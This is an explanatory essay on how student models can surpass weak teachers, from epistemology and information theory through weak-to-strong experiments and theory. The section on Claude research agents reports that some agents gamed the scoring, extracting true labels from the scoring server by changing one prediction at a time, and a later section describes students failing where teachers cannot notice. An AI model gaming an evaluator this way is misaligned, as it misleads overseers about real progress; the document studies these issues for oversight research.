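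Ted Warfield's "Knowledge from Falsehood" (2005) contains the best-known counterexamples to counter-closure, including the lecturer's handouts. In another, a man with a 7:00 meeting reads 2:58 on his trusted watch and concludes that he is not late. The time is actually 2:57, but he surely knows that he is not late.

A false premise can do more harm than this. Suppose a woman sees her classmate Nogot driving a Ford that he says is his, and concludes that someone in the class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another classmate, Havit, does, so her conclusion is true only by luck. One common explanation of the difference is that the man with the watch would still have good grounds for his conclusion if he learned the exact time, whereas the woman would have none if she learned that Nogot doesn't own a Ford.

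Defenders of counter-closure reply that the man really relies on a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58. Critics find it odd that a one-minute error in his watch would change which premise he is reasoning from.

The accuracy of a teacher's labels does not determine whether a student's answers are well founded. If a teacher's estimates of house prices are all 1% too high, a student can still learn from them to tell cheap houses from expensive ones. But if a teacher labels photographs "wolf" whenever there is snow in the background, its labels will all be correct as long as every wolf in the training photographs, and no other animal, is standing in snow. A student that learns the same rule will then fail on a wolf in a forest without snow.

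Counter-closure is also hard to apply to training because it concerns conclusions that depend on a particular premise. A student's answer usually depends on many labels, and removing one false label may not change the answer. A more general argument considers all the labels together.

### The data-processing argument

The strongest case that a student cannot gain anything comes from information theory. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the truth about some set of questions, D the teacher's labels and Z the trained student. If the truth can reach the student only through the labels, then

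I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

This is the data-processing inequality. It means that the student cannot hold more information about the truth than the whole set of labels does. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, prove it by writing the information that the labels and the student jointly hold about the truth in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z).

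The vertical bar means "given". I(X;Z|D) is the information that the student adds for someone who already has the labels, and it is zero because the student has no other access to the truth. I(X;D|Z) is the information that the labels add for someone who already has the student, and it cannot be negative. So I(X;Z) is at most I(X;D).

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that the result holds for randomized processing as well as for fixed procedures. Neither a cleverer training method nor lucky sampling can therefore get around it. Li and colleagues apply the result to a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs. With no other source of information, each version can hold at most as much information about the truth as the one before, and in practice usually holds less.

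This resembles the claim that a chain of testimony cannot end with knowledge that no earlier speaker had. But the inequality limits information, not accuracy. A teacher that got every yes-or-no question wrong would supply as much information as one that was always right, because anyone who knew about the fault could reverse its answers. Bertha, the consistent liar, is similar because her false beliefs about animals still carry information, which her lying turns into true statements. A student could likewise become more accurate than its teacher without having more information, if something in its training pushed its answers in the right direction.

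### Pooling many labels

The limit also depends on the whole set of labels, which can hold far more information than any one of them. Suppose five teachers answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

A student that learned to give the majority answer would be right about 84% of the time, although none of its teachers is right more than 70% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a single label provides about 0.12 bits of information about the correct answer, the majority answer 0.36 bits, and all five labels together 0.45 bits. The student's answer therefore provides about three times as much information as any one label, but less than all five together, as the inequality requires.

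If all five teachers make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, as often as any one of them. Real teachers' mistakes probably overlap only partly. If they make the same mistakes on half the questions and independent mistakes on the other half, the majority of five labels is right about 77% of the time, and more labels can't raise that above 85%. Pooling can also lower accuracy when each teacher is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

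A language model trained on many experts' answers can give the majority answer without anyone counting votes. *Transcendence* (2024) considers such a model, which learns how often the experts choose each answer. If four out of five experts say yes, the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. The model would gain nothing by picking answers at those rates, but developers can lower its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favors its most probable answer. At a low temperature, it outputs "yes" almost every time. *Transcendence* proves that this can make the model better than its best expert, provided that the model's most probable answers are better than that expert's. Such a student could match its teachers' probabilities exactly and differ from them only in how it chooses an answer.

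Many training sets have only one label per question, but a student can still pool labels across similar questions. If it treats a hundred similar film reviews alike, it cannot reproduce one stray label without changing its answer to the other 99. But it will learn a mistake the teacher makes on all of them.

Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether replies met a list of requirements, and had it score 1,000 replies 16 times each. Only 24% of the replies got identical verdicts all 16 times. Another model trained on these scores still learned to follow instructions well on unfamiliar tasks, apparently because the judge's random errors canceled out.

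In the other case, they were training a judge to recognize correct solutions. All the correct examples were long answers from Gemini models, and all the incorrect ones were short answers from MiMo models, so the judge learned to tell long answers from short ones. More examples of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake, and the judge's accuracy started to improve again only after the researchers rebalanced the sources.

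### Other sources of gain

Besides pooling, a student can gain reliability from its own pretraining, from an outside signal that selects among outputs, and from computation. All three are consistent with the data-processing inequality, but for different reasons.

| Source of gain | Relation to the inequality | When it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling labels | Stays within the limit set by the whole label set | The labels all share the same errors |
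| Pretraining | Raises the limit, because the student has information from elsewhere | The labels already contain everything relevant that the student learned |
| Outside signal | Raises the limit for the same reason | The signal depends only on the labels or on the student |
| Computation | Can increase usable information, which the inequality does not cover | The results contain nothing new that the student can learn |

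A pretrained student has read a great deal before it sees its first label, so the labels are not its only source of truth. It can combine them with what it already knows, as Bill in the library combined Susan's report with what he had seen himself to learn which twin broke the statue. If the labels only have to draw out an ability that the student already has, a few mostly correct ones could be enough. How much the student gains depends on how far its knowledge differs from the teacher's. If both models learned the same misconceptions from the same text, the student's pretraining will not correct the teacher's labels on those points.

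An outside signal is any test or source of feedback that the labels and the student do not themselves determine, such as running several model-written programs to see which ones work. If S is the signal, Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D).

The last term is the information about the truth that the signal adds beyond what the labels already contain. Random sampling supplies a variety of programs but adds no such information by itself. The test adds it by showing which programs to keep.

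The signal also has to stay independent of the student. Li and colleagues had a judge model develop its own criteria for assessing replies, then repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts. Its criticisms looked plausible in every round, but it accepted fewer replies each time until it was rejecting nearly all of them, even though the replies had not changed.

Computation can help even when it adds no new information in the usual sense. Mutual information, the usual measure, assumes unlimited computing power, which real learners don't have. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text from it, so decrypting it adds no information in the usual sense, but a human reader can understand only the decrypted version.

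*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of board games but no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Because the rules and the training procedure are both short, the standard measures imply that it learned almost nothing, which is clearly wrong.

More computation does not always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. They ran three rules for 48 steps each, using the same amount of computing for each rule, and had the models predict the final row from the first. One rule was so simple that the models quickly learned the little there was to learn. Another produced rows that they could not predict at all. The models learned much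 only from the third rule, improving slowly as they picked up more of its structure.

A student probably benefits most from training on answers that its teacher can work out, but too slowly to do so for every question. A teacher may need an hour to solve a problem whose solution is implicit in facts it already has, and training on the result can let the student give the answer quickly. This does not protect the student from false premises, since a correct calculation from a wrong figure usually gives a wrong answer.

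### Inherited, filtered and laundered errors

A source of gain helps on a particular question when the student filters out the teacher's mistakes rather than inheriting them. Suppose a teacher labels sarcastic film reviews as positive because they contain words of praise, and also mislabels a few ordinary reviews at random. If the student learns from these labels to call sarcastic reviews positive, it has inherited that error. It has filtered out the random errors if it correctly labels the ordinary reviews that the teacher got wrong.

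A student and teacher may make the same mistake because both learned it from the same pretraining text, not because the student learned it from the teacher. A developer can investigate by testing the student before and after it trains on the teacher's labels. A student can also make new mistakes, so filtering out some of the teacher's errors does not guarantee that the student will be more accurate overall.

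A laundered error is an inherited error that seems to have independent support because its origin is hidden. Suppose a developer trains five students on one teacher's labels, and a user asks all five the same yes-or-no question. Each student is right 70% of the time, and all five give the same answer. If their mistakes were independent, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, that answer would have about a 98.6% chance of being right. If the students inherited all their mistakes from the teacher, the chance is still 70%. A user who doesn't know that the students shared a teacher could easily assume 98.6% when the correct figure is 70%.

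Errors that a student learns from its teacher are also hard to correct. Someone who finds out that a friend has been lying can reconsider everything the friend said, but a trained student has no comparable record of which answers came from which labels. Correcting the teacher doesn't change a student that has already finished training. To discover the error, the user needs an independent check, meaning a test whose mistakes have different causes from the teacher's, which rules out asking another student of the same teacher.

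## Strong models trained on weaker models' labels: the experiments

Most researchers who study weak-to-strong training use a 2023 design that measures how much a strong student outperforms its weaker teacher.

### Measuring the gain

Burns and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on the true labels for half of the training examples. The teacher then labeled the other half.
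2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The score is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the copy trained on true labels, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

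In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly identified the object in a photograph 56.6% of the time. The student, a newer vision model, reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with the true ones. Its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42. Another student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, about 0.58, because it reached only 63.7% with the true ones. A student can therefore have a high PGR without being very accurate, if the teacher's errors lower its accuracy only a little.

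### The 2023 results

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The students were tested on 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

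In the chess experiments, the models had to find the best move in puzzle positions. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, but it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For any given teacher, it fell as the student grew. Some students of very weak teachers did worse than they had before training on the labels.

The third task was reward modeling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task was the closest of the three to how companies shape their models' behavior. It also had the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

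### Learning the teacher's mistakes

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but they also picked up some of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer, and found that this rate was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80, at least ten of their shared answers must be wrong.

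Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those errors and training rewarded every student for matching the teacher. This suggests that the true pattern is easier for a large pretrained model to learn than a small model's mistakes are, at least from a limited number of examples.

Students began to copy their teachers' mistakes during training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but identifying that point requires the true answers.

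Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a way to let the student disagree with its teacher. Their auxiliary confidence loss changes the target that the student trains toward:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose the teacher gives a film review a 30% chance of being positive, while the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 30%. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. The researchers started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels had the most influence early.

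With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced agreement between student and teacher, mainly on questions that the teacher got wrong. But it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and it lowered performance on some datasets. It also used the fact that half of the answers were yes to decide how to round the student's predictions. The method reinforces whatever the student already tends to answer, so it can help only if the student's answers are better than the teacher's where the two disagree.

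Another method, bootstrapping, replaces one large step with several small ones. The teacher's labels train a slightly larger model, which then labels new examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Bootstrapping with two intermediate models clearly improved results on chess, where small steps had worked much better than large ones. It helped only a little in early tests on language tasks, and not at all on reward modeling.

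### Why the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments may understate how hard it is for people to supervise models more capable than themselves.

Future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors than these students were. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people will write, including their mistakes, but it had not taught these students to predict a small model's mistakes. To see how much this could matter, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, but it fits Li and Cai's result that a student inherits the teacher errors it can represent.

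The students had also probably seen human-level answers to many of these questions, or to very similar ones, in their pretraining text. A model that surpassed people could not have learned its extra knowledge from human answers, so that knowledge might be harder to draw out.

The AlexNet experiment was partly a response to this second concern. Its students had learned only from unlabeled images, and they still recovered about half of the gap. This is good evidence that a student does not need to have seen the answers before, but it does not show that the same would hold for more complicated tasks, such as judging whether a long program is safe to run.

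### A replication with open models

When EleutherAI repeated the language experiments, it used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. On four of its 25 datasets, all the models scored nearly perfectly, which left no gap to recover. The student beat the teacher on the other 21.

EleutherAI then tried to enlarge the gain, mostly without success. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences were too uneven to rule out chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it at these model sizes. Two other changes to the training objective were no better. The group also trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activity and used them to remove or replace suspicious labels, but this usually gave worse results than leaving the labels alone.

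In another test, the trained student relabeled its own training examples, and a fresh copy of the model then learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement, even though the student was more accurate than the teacher that produced the original labels.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. Models trained on true labels still performed better, but true labels can add new knowledge as well as draw out existing knowledge, so a gap between the student and this ceiling does not show that the student has unused knowledge.

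### Claude agents search for better methods

Results from 2026 suggest that, on at least some tasks, ordinary training leaves much of the student's ability unused. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem as independent research agents. The student again had to pick the better of two chatbot replies, and both teacher and student were small Qwen models. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

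Each agent had its own workspace, shared its findings on a forum, and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that without these starting points the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about triple the human score.

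One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the fact that the better of two replies is still the better one when the model reads them in the opposite order. It has four main stages:

1. A search through the student's internal activity looks for a pattern that gives confident and opposite readings when the two replies change places. This technique, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It cannot tell which end of the pattern means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.
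2. The method compares each of the teacher's labels with this pattern. Labels that agree with it get more weight in training, and labels that conflict with it get very little.
3. The student trains briefly on the reweighted labels.
4. The method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves toward those that make its answers more confident and more consistent.

If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the student gives to reply A being better, in one order and then in the other, its consistency is

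1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

A student that gives reply A a 90% chance in both orders has a consistency of 1. If its estimate falls to 40% when the replies are swapped, its consistency is 0.5. The last stage does not use the teacher, which makes the method an odd kind of weak-to-strong training, since the teacher's labels mostly point the student in the right direction.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness of uncertain reliability. Before training the student, it asks it to compare the two replies in several different wordings and in both orders, which gives a first estimate of the answer. It then estimates how likely the teacher is to be right about each example, and combines the two estimates by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the student gives reply A a 20% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 70% of the time on examples of this kind, says that A is better.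 The combined probability is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%,

so the student trains on an example that leans toward B, despite the teacher's label. A hearer who already has some evidence should weigh what a speaker says in just this way.

The figure of 0.97 needs qualification because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and used the scores, which were based on the true answers, to choose their methods. The student never trained on those answers, but they still influenced it through the choice of methods. People supervising a system whose answers they could not check might use the finished methods, but they could not search for new ones this way.

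It is fairer to test the methods on tasks the agents did not use in their search. The researchers tried two of them on judging whether solutions to math and coding problems were correct, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human result. The other reached 0.75 on math but lowered performance on code. It depended heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code than for math.

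Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they did not question the model well enough, because they had it choose between A and B without reasoning first.

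Some of the agents' other high scores did not come from weak-to-strong training. On the math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student choose it. On code, agents ran the programs on test cases, or worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be right. Another trick was to recover true labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

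Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works, and a more independent check than any teacher's label. But the resulting PGR would not measure what a student can learn from a weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and some of the ones that relied on patterns in the math and coding data also worked on the harder problems meant to expose them.

### Learning which labels to believe

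A developer can also try to identify the teacher's correct labels before training the student. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network on a dataset with true labels. The network uses the teacher's internal activity at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. It then scores the teacher's answers to different questions, for which the developer has no true labels, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

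The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three kinds of task. The teachers were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters and the students had 14 billion, except in math, where the teachers had 1.7 billion and the students had 8 billion. Within each task, every student trained on the same number of examples.

| Task | Teacher | Student before training | Trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | Trained on the most trusted labels | Trained on true labels |
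|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition math | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On general knowledge, the student trained on trusted labels did as well as the one trained on true labels, but it was already far better than its teacher before training. The untrained student had a PGR of 0.78 by Burns and colleagues' formula, and training on random teacher labels raised it to 0.97. A student can therefore have a high PGR because it could already answer most of the questions, even if it learned little from the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's.

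The chess result is more striking, because the student did better with selected teacher labels than with true ones. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. About 5% of the selected moves differed from those the dataset listed as correct, and a chess program often rated the teacher's move as stronger, but when the researchers replaced these moves with the dataset's own, the score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, which may have helped, although easier puzzles alone improved only the smaller students.

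Another experiment repeated the process up a chain of models, with each student teaching the next. The final 14-billion-parameter student solved 48.2% of the puzzles. This supports the earlier finding that bootstrapping works well for chess, although a chain without the filter reached only 39.1%.

The filter needs some true labels, from which the developer in effect learns to recognize when this teacher is likely to be right. The gain comes partly from the student's knowledge and partly from those labels, which are an outside signal. The filter worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but much less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

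A weak model can also help without labeling anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model writes an answer, the weak model criticizes it, and the strong model revises it. On 60 competition math problems, Qwen3-8B answered 71.7% correctly alone and 75% after criticism from a model that solved only 40% on its own, a difference of two problems. With a different pair of models, scores for following detailed instructions improved more, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

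Some of this improvement probably comes from having a second try. On the instruction-following task, Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When the model had 16 attempts at each task, it produced at least one correct answer 88.0% of the time with these bad critiques, compared with 77.8% with no critiques and 90.8% with the ordinary ones. But on a set of difficult science questions, the bad critiques eliminated the benefit. The researchers then trained the strong model to give the improved answers without a critic. They kept only critiques that led to correct answers, so this method also relies on an outside signal.

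### Honesty and other traits

Most of these experiments measure accuracy on questions with definite answers. Evidence about honesty and safety is thinner and less encouraging.

*Generalizing Trust* found that, without special training for any trait, students were more robust than their teachers to unfamiliar and hostile inputs, but not fairer. When the researchers trained only the teacher for these traits, the student surpassed it only in robustness to unfamiliar inputs. Training the teacher for a trait is therefore not enough to make the student surpass it in that trait, even when the student is more capable.

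*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tested harmlessness and found that students were less harmful than their teachers in most cases. The researchers also gave some students a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness and examined where their behavior got worse. Some of the failures occurred in cases that the student understood and the teacher did not, so the teacher would be unable to notice them. This problem grew with the difference in ability between the two models. The paper calls it deception, but its score only measures where the failures occur and does not show that a student meant to hide anything.

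Methods that use a student's internal consistency rely on the truth being the most prominent consistent pattern in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this assumption on methods that use no labels, or labels only for easier questions. In one task, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. When the question mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.

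They also used the methods to judge whether statements by politicians and other public figures were correct. Nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about solutions to math problems.

Contrast-consistent search, which the Claude agents used in the method that reached 0.93, was among the techniques that failed in tests by Canavan and colleagues, though they did not test weak-to-strong training itself. A model that always prefers the longer reply is perfectly consistent, because it picks the same reply when the two change places. The teacher's labels offer some protection because they help determine the pattern, but they would offer little if the teacher also preferred longer replies.

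### Knowledge drawn out or knowledge created?

Burns and colleagues explain their results mainly as elicitation, in which the weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has from pretraining. Several of their experiments support this. For example, the largest models often did about as well after seeing five correctly labeled examples in a prompt as after full fine-tuning, and five examples are too few to teach a model much about ethics or science.

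The researchers also found that training a student on a weak teacher's partly wrong labels made the true answers easier to predict from the student's internal activity. A simple classifier trained on true labels was right 72% of the time using the original model's activity. After the model had trained on the weak teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on true labels. On reward modeling, it also helped to train the student on the conversations beforehand, without indicating which replies people preferred.

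The later results fit the same explanation. On general knowledge, the student in *Trust Functions* was far ahead of its teacher before training. One of the Claude agents' methods worked on math, where the student's untrained judgments were fairly good, and failed on code, where they were not. The chess student went from solving none of the puzzles to solving 38% after learning from a teacher that solved only 7%. This makes more sense if the labels mainly taught it how to respond to a puzzle.

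Weak labels probably do more than elicit what the student already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a small neural network whose pretraining has narrowed the search for the pattern in the input that determines the answer, but hasn't identified it. The teacher's labels supply the missing information. If inputs have 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed the search to 100, the student needs on the order of 100^(3/2), or 1,000, examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner without this pretraining would need at least about 10,000.

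In this model, the labels supply something the student lacked. Errors in the labels also limit the result, because the proof does not guarantee that the student will locate the feature more precisely than its teacher. Awano and Suzuki therefore explain how a weak teacher can make a strong model's knowledge usable, but their result alone does not explain how the student becomes more accurate than the teacher at the same task.

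The AlexNet experiment is the best candidate for knowledge that neither model had before. The student could tell images apart very well but had never learned which groups people call "dogs" or "trucks". AlexNet had learned the names but mislabeled 43% of the images. After training on AlexNet's labels, the student correctly labeled many images that AlexNet had gotten wrong. This resembles the case of the twins in the library, where one person's report and another's observation together identified the culprit.

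In that sense, training can create knowledge, or at least reliable answers that neither model could give before. The teacher's labels supplied the category names and usually matched them to the right images, but the student's own grasp of the images made it more accurate than the labels. For the language tasks, the student's pretraining data probably included similar questions and answers, so most of the gain seems to come from knowledge the student already had.

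## Which teacher errors a student filters out, and why

Mathematical work since 2024 helps explain why the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did not repeat all their teachers' errors. In the simplest account, a student copies the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and drops the rest.

### An example with house prices

Suppose half the houses in a town are large and half are small, and half the houses of each size have red doors. Large houses are worth $300,000 and small ones $200,000, whatever the color of the door.

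Teacher A's estimates are $10,000 too high for large houses and $10,000 too low for small ones. Teacher A also adds $20,000 for a red door and subtracts $20,000 for any other color. Teacher B makes the same two mistakes with the amounts swapped, $20,000 for house size and $10,000 for door color.

The student model receives each house's size but not its door color. It can therefore give only one estimate for all large houses and one for all small ones, and training moves each estimate to the average of the teacher's labels for that size. The table gives the resulting errors in thousands of dollars, except in the last row, which squares errors measured in units of $10,000.

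| House | Teacher A | Student of A | Teacher B | Student of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, red door | +30 | +10 | +30 | +20 |
| Large, other door | −10 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Small, red door | +10 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Small, other door | −30 | −10 | −30 | −20 |
| Average squared error | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The two teachers are equally accurate, but A's student has a quarter of the squared error of B's student. This is because averaging cancels out mistakes about doors but not mistakes about size.

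Geometrically, size and door color are two directions at right angles, and the student can represent only size. Teacher A's error has length 1 in the size direction and length 2 in the door direction, so its total squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, of which the student keeps only 1² = 1. Teacher B's error has length 2 in the size direction and length 1 in the door direction, so its total squared error is also 5, but the student keeps 2² = 4.

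### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* contains a general version of this result. It measures error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's. The theorem is that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

With teacher A, the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 5 − 4 = 1. With teacher B, the misfit is 1 and the student's error is 5 − 1 = 4. The student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the misfit, which is how much the two still disagree when training ends.

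The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point in space, with the average squared difference between two sets as the squared distance between their points. The functions the student can learn form a region of this space. The theorem assumes that this region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher.

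From that point, the lines to the truth and to the teacher must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, so the student would not have been at the closest point. In a triangle with such an angle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to at most the square of the longest, which here runs from the teacher to the truth. If the region is flat and extends without limit, as in the house-price example, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the formula becomes an equality.

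The convexity assumption holds when a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only its final linear layer. It usually fails when training changes the whole network. The theorem also covers only numerical predictions with squared error, not the yes-or-no questions in most weak-to-strong experiments.

Disagreeing with the teacher does not in itself make a student better. A student that gave random answers would have a large misfit and no gain. In experiments with the roles reversed, where the better model taught the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. The larger model is not always the better one. When pretraining shrank from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, an eight-layer network developed a poorer representation than a two-layer network and did worse than the smaller network that taught it.

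In tests on real data, the student, a pretrained chemistry model, learned to predict molecular properties such as solubility from teachers that were much smaller versions of it. The student's gains over its teachers were close to the misfits. On one dataset, the researchers compared students of eight different teachers and picked the one with the smallest difference between its teacher's error and its misfit, which was 0.90. That student also had the lowest true error of the eight, but at 1.07 the error was above 0.90, so the theorem's assumptions held only approximately. The method also needs the teacher's true error, which nobody can calculate without some true labels.

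### What a teacher is worth to a particular student

A student often cannot represent the truth exactly. Li and Cai give an exact formula for this case, for a student that training moves to the closest point in a flat region:

student's error = floor + inherited error.

The floor is the error that the student would have even if it trained on true labels. Since the teacher's error is the sum of its inherited and filtered parts, the gain is

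gain = filtered error − floor.

Suppose house prices also depend on gardens, which both teachers account for correctly but the student cannot observe, and that this adds an unavoidable 2 to each student's error. The errors are now 3 for A's student and 6 for B's, the same figures as in Li and Cai's example. A's student still improves on its teacher's error of 5, but B's student does worse than its teacher.

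A developer with several teachers might combine their labels and give the most accurate teachers the most weight. This can go badly wrong. Suppose teacher C has a squared error of 10, of which the student would inherit only 0.1. Teacher D has a squared error of 1, of which the student would inherit 0.9, and the two teachers' errors are unrelated. The most accurate blend of their labels gives C a weight of 1/11 and D a weight of 10/11. A student trained on that blend inherits an error of

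(1/11)² × 0.1 + (10/11)² × 0.9 ≈ 0.74.

The best weights for the student are 0.9 for C and 0.1 for D, which reduce the inherited error to 0.09. If the student inherited only 0.001 of C's error, with C's total still at 10, the accuracy-based weights would again leave it with 0.74, while the best weights would leave it with about 0.001. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two results has no upper limit, although the absolute loss stays bounded (below 0.75 in this example).

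Choosing the teacher that the student improves on most is unreliable, because a large improvement may only mean that the teacher was very bad. The student's remaining error is what matters, and a developer would need some true labels to measure it.

Many training methods stop the student short of the closest point by shrinking its predictions toward zero, to keep it from fitting noise. The formula then needs an extra term because a teacher's error can offset the student's bias. In an extreme case, training always moves the student only halfway from zero to the label. If the true value is 1 and the teacher's label is 2, the student learns the correct value. A perfect teacher would give the label 1, and the student would learn 0.5.

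It is unclear how often, in practice, a teacher's accuracy is a misleading guide to its value to the student. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.34 when the teachers' errors followed a pattern, compared with 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions. All their experiments use artificial data, and their theory assumes that every teacher's labels go through the same linear training method.

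### Why a capable student does not copy everything

The student in the house-price example filters out mistakes about doors because it has no information about doors. That explanation does not seem to fit the success of large models, which can represent a great deal and can often memorize every label they receive. Other results suggest that a student can also filter out errors that it could represent but does not learn during training.

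*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which teacher errors a student filters out, for linear models that see each example once. The student learns fastest in the directions where its features vary most across the data. It inherits the teacher's error in full in the directions it has already learned, but only a small fraction of the error in the others.

Stopping the student's training early helps if the task depends on only a few directions, which the student learns first, while the teacher's noise is spread over many. With longer training, the student learns more of the task but also more of the noise, so it is best to stop at an intermediate point. Under these assumptions, and if both models can represent the task, Wu and colleagues show that the performance gap recovered approaches 1 as the teacher's own training set grows.

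A teacher's omissions are harder for a student to filter out. If gardens affect house prices but the teacher ignores them, a student given data on gardens learns from the teacher's labels that gardens do not matter. Wu and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, a student trained on such a teacher's labels is less accurate than one trained on true labels.

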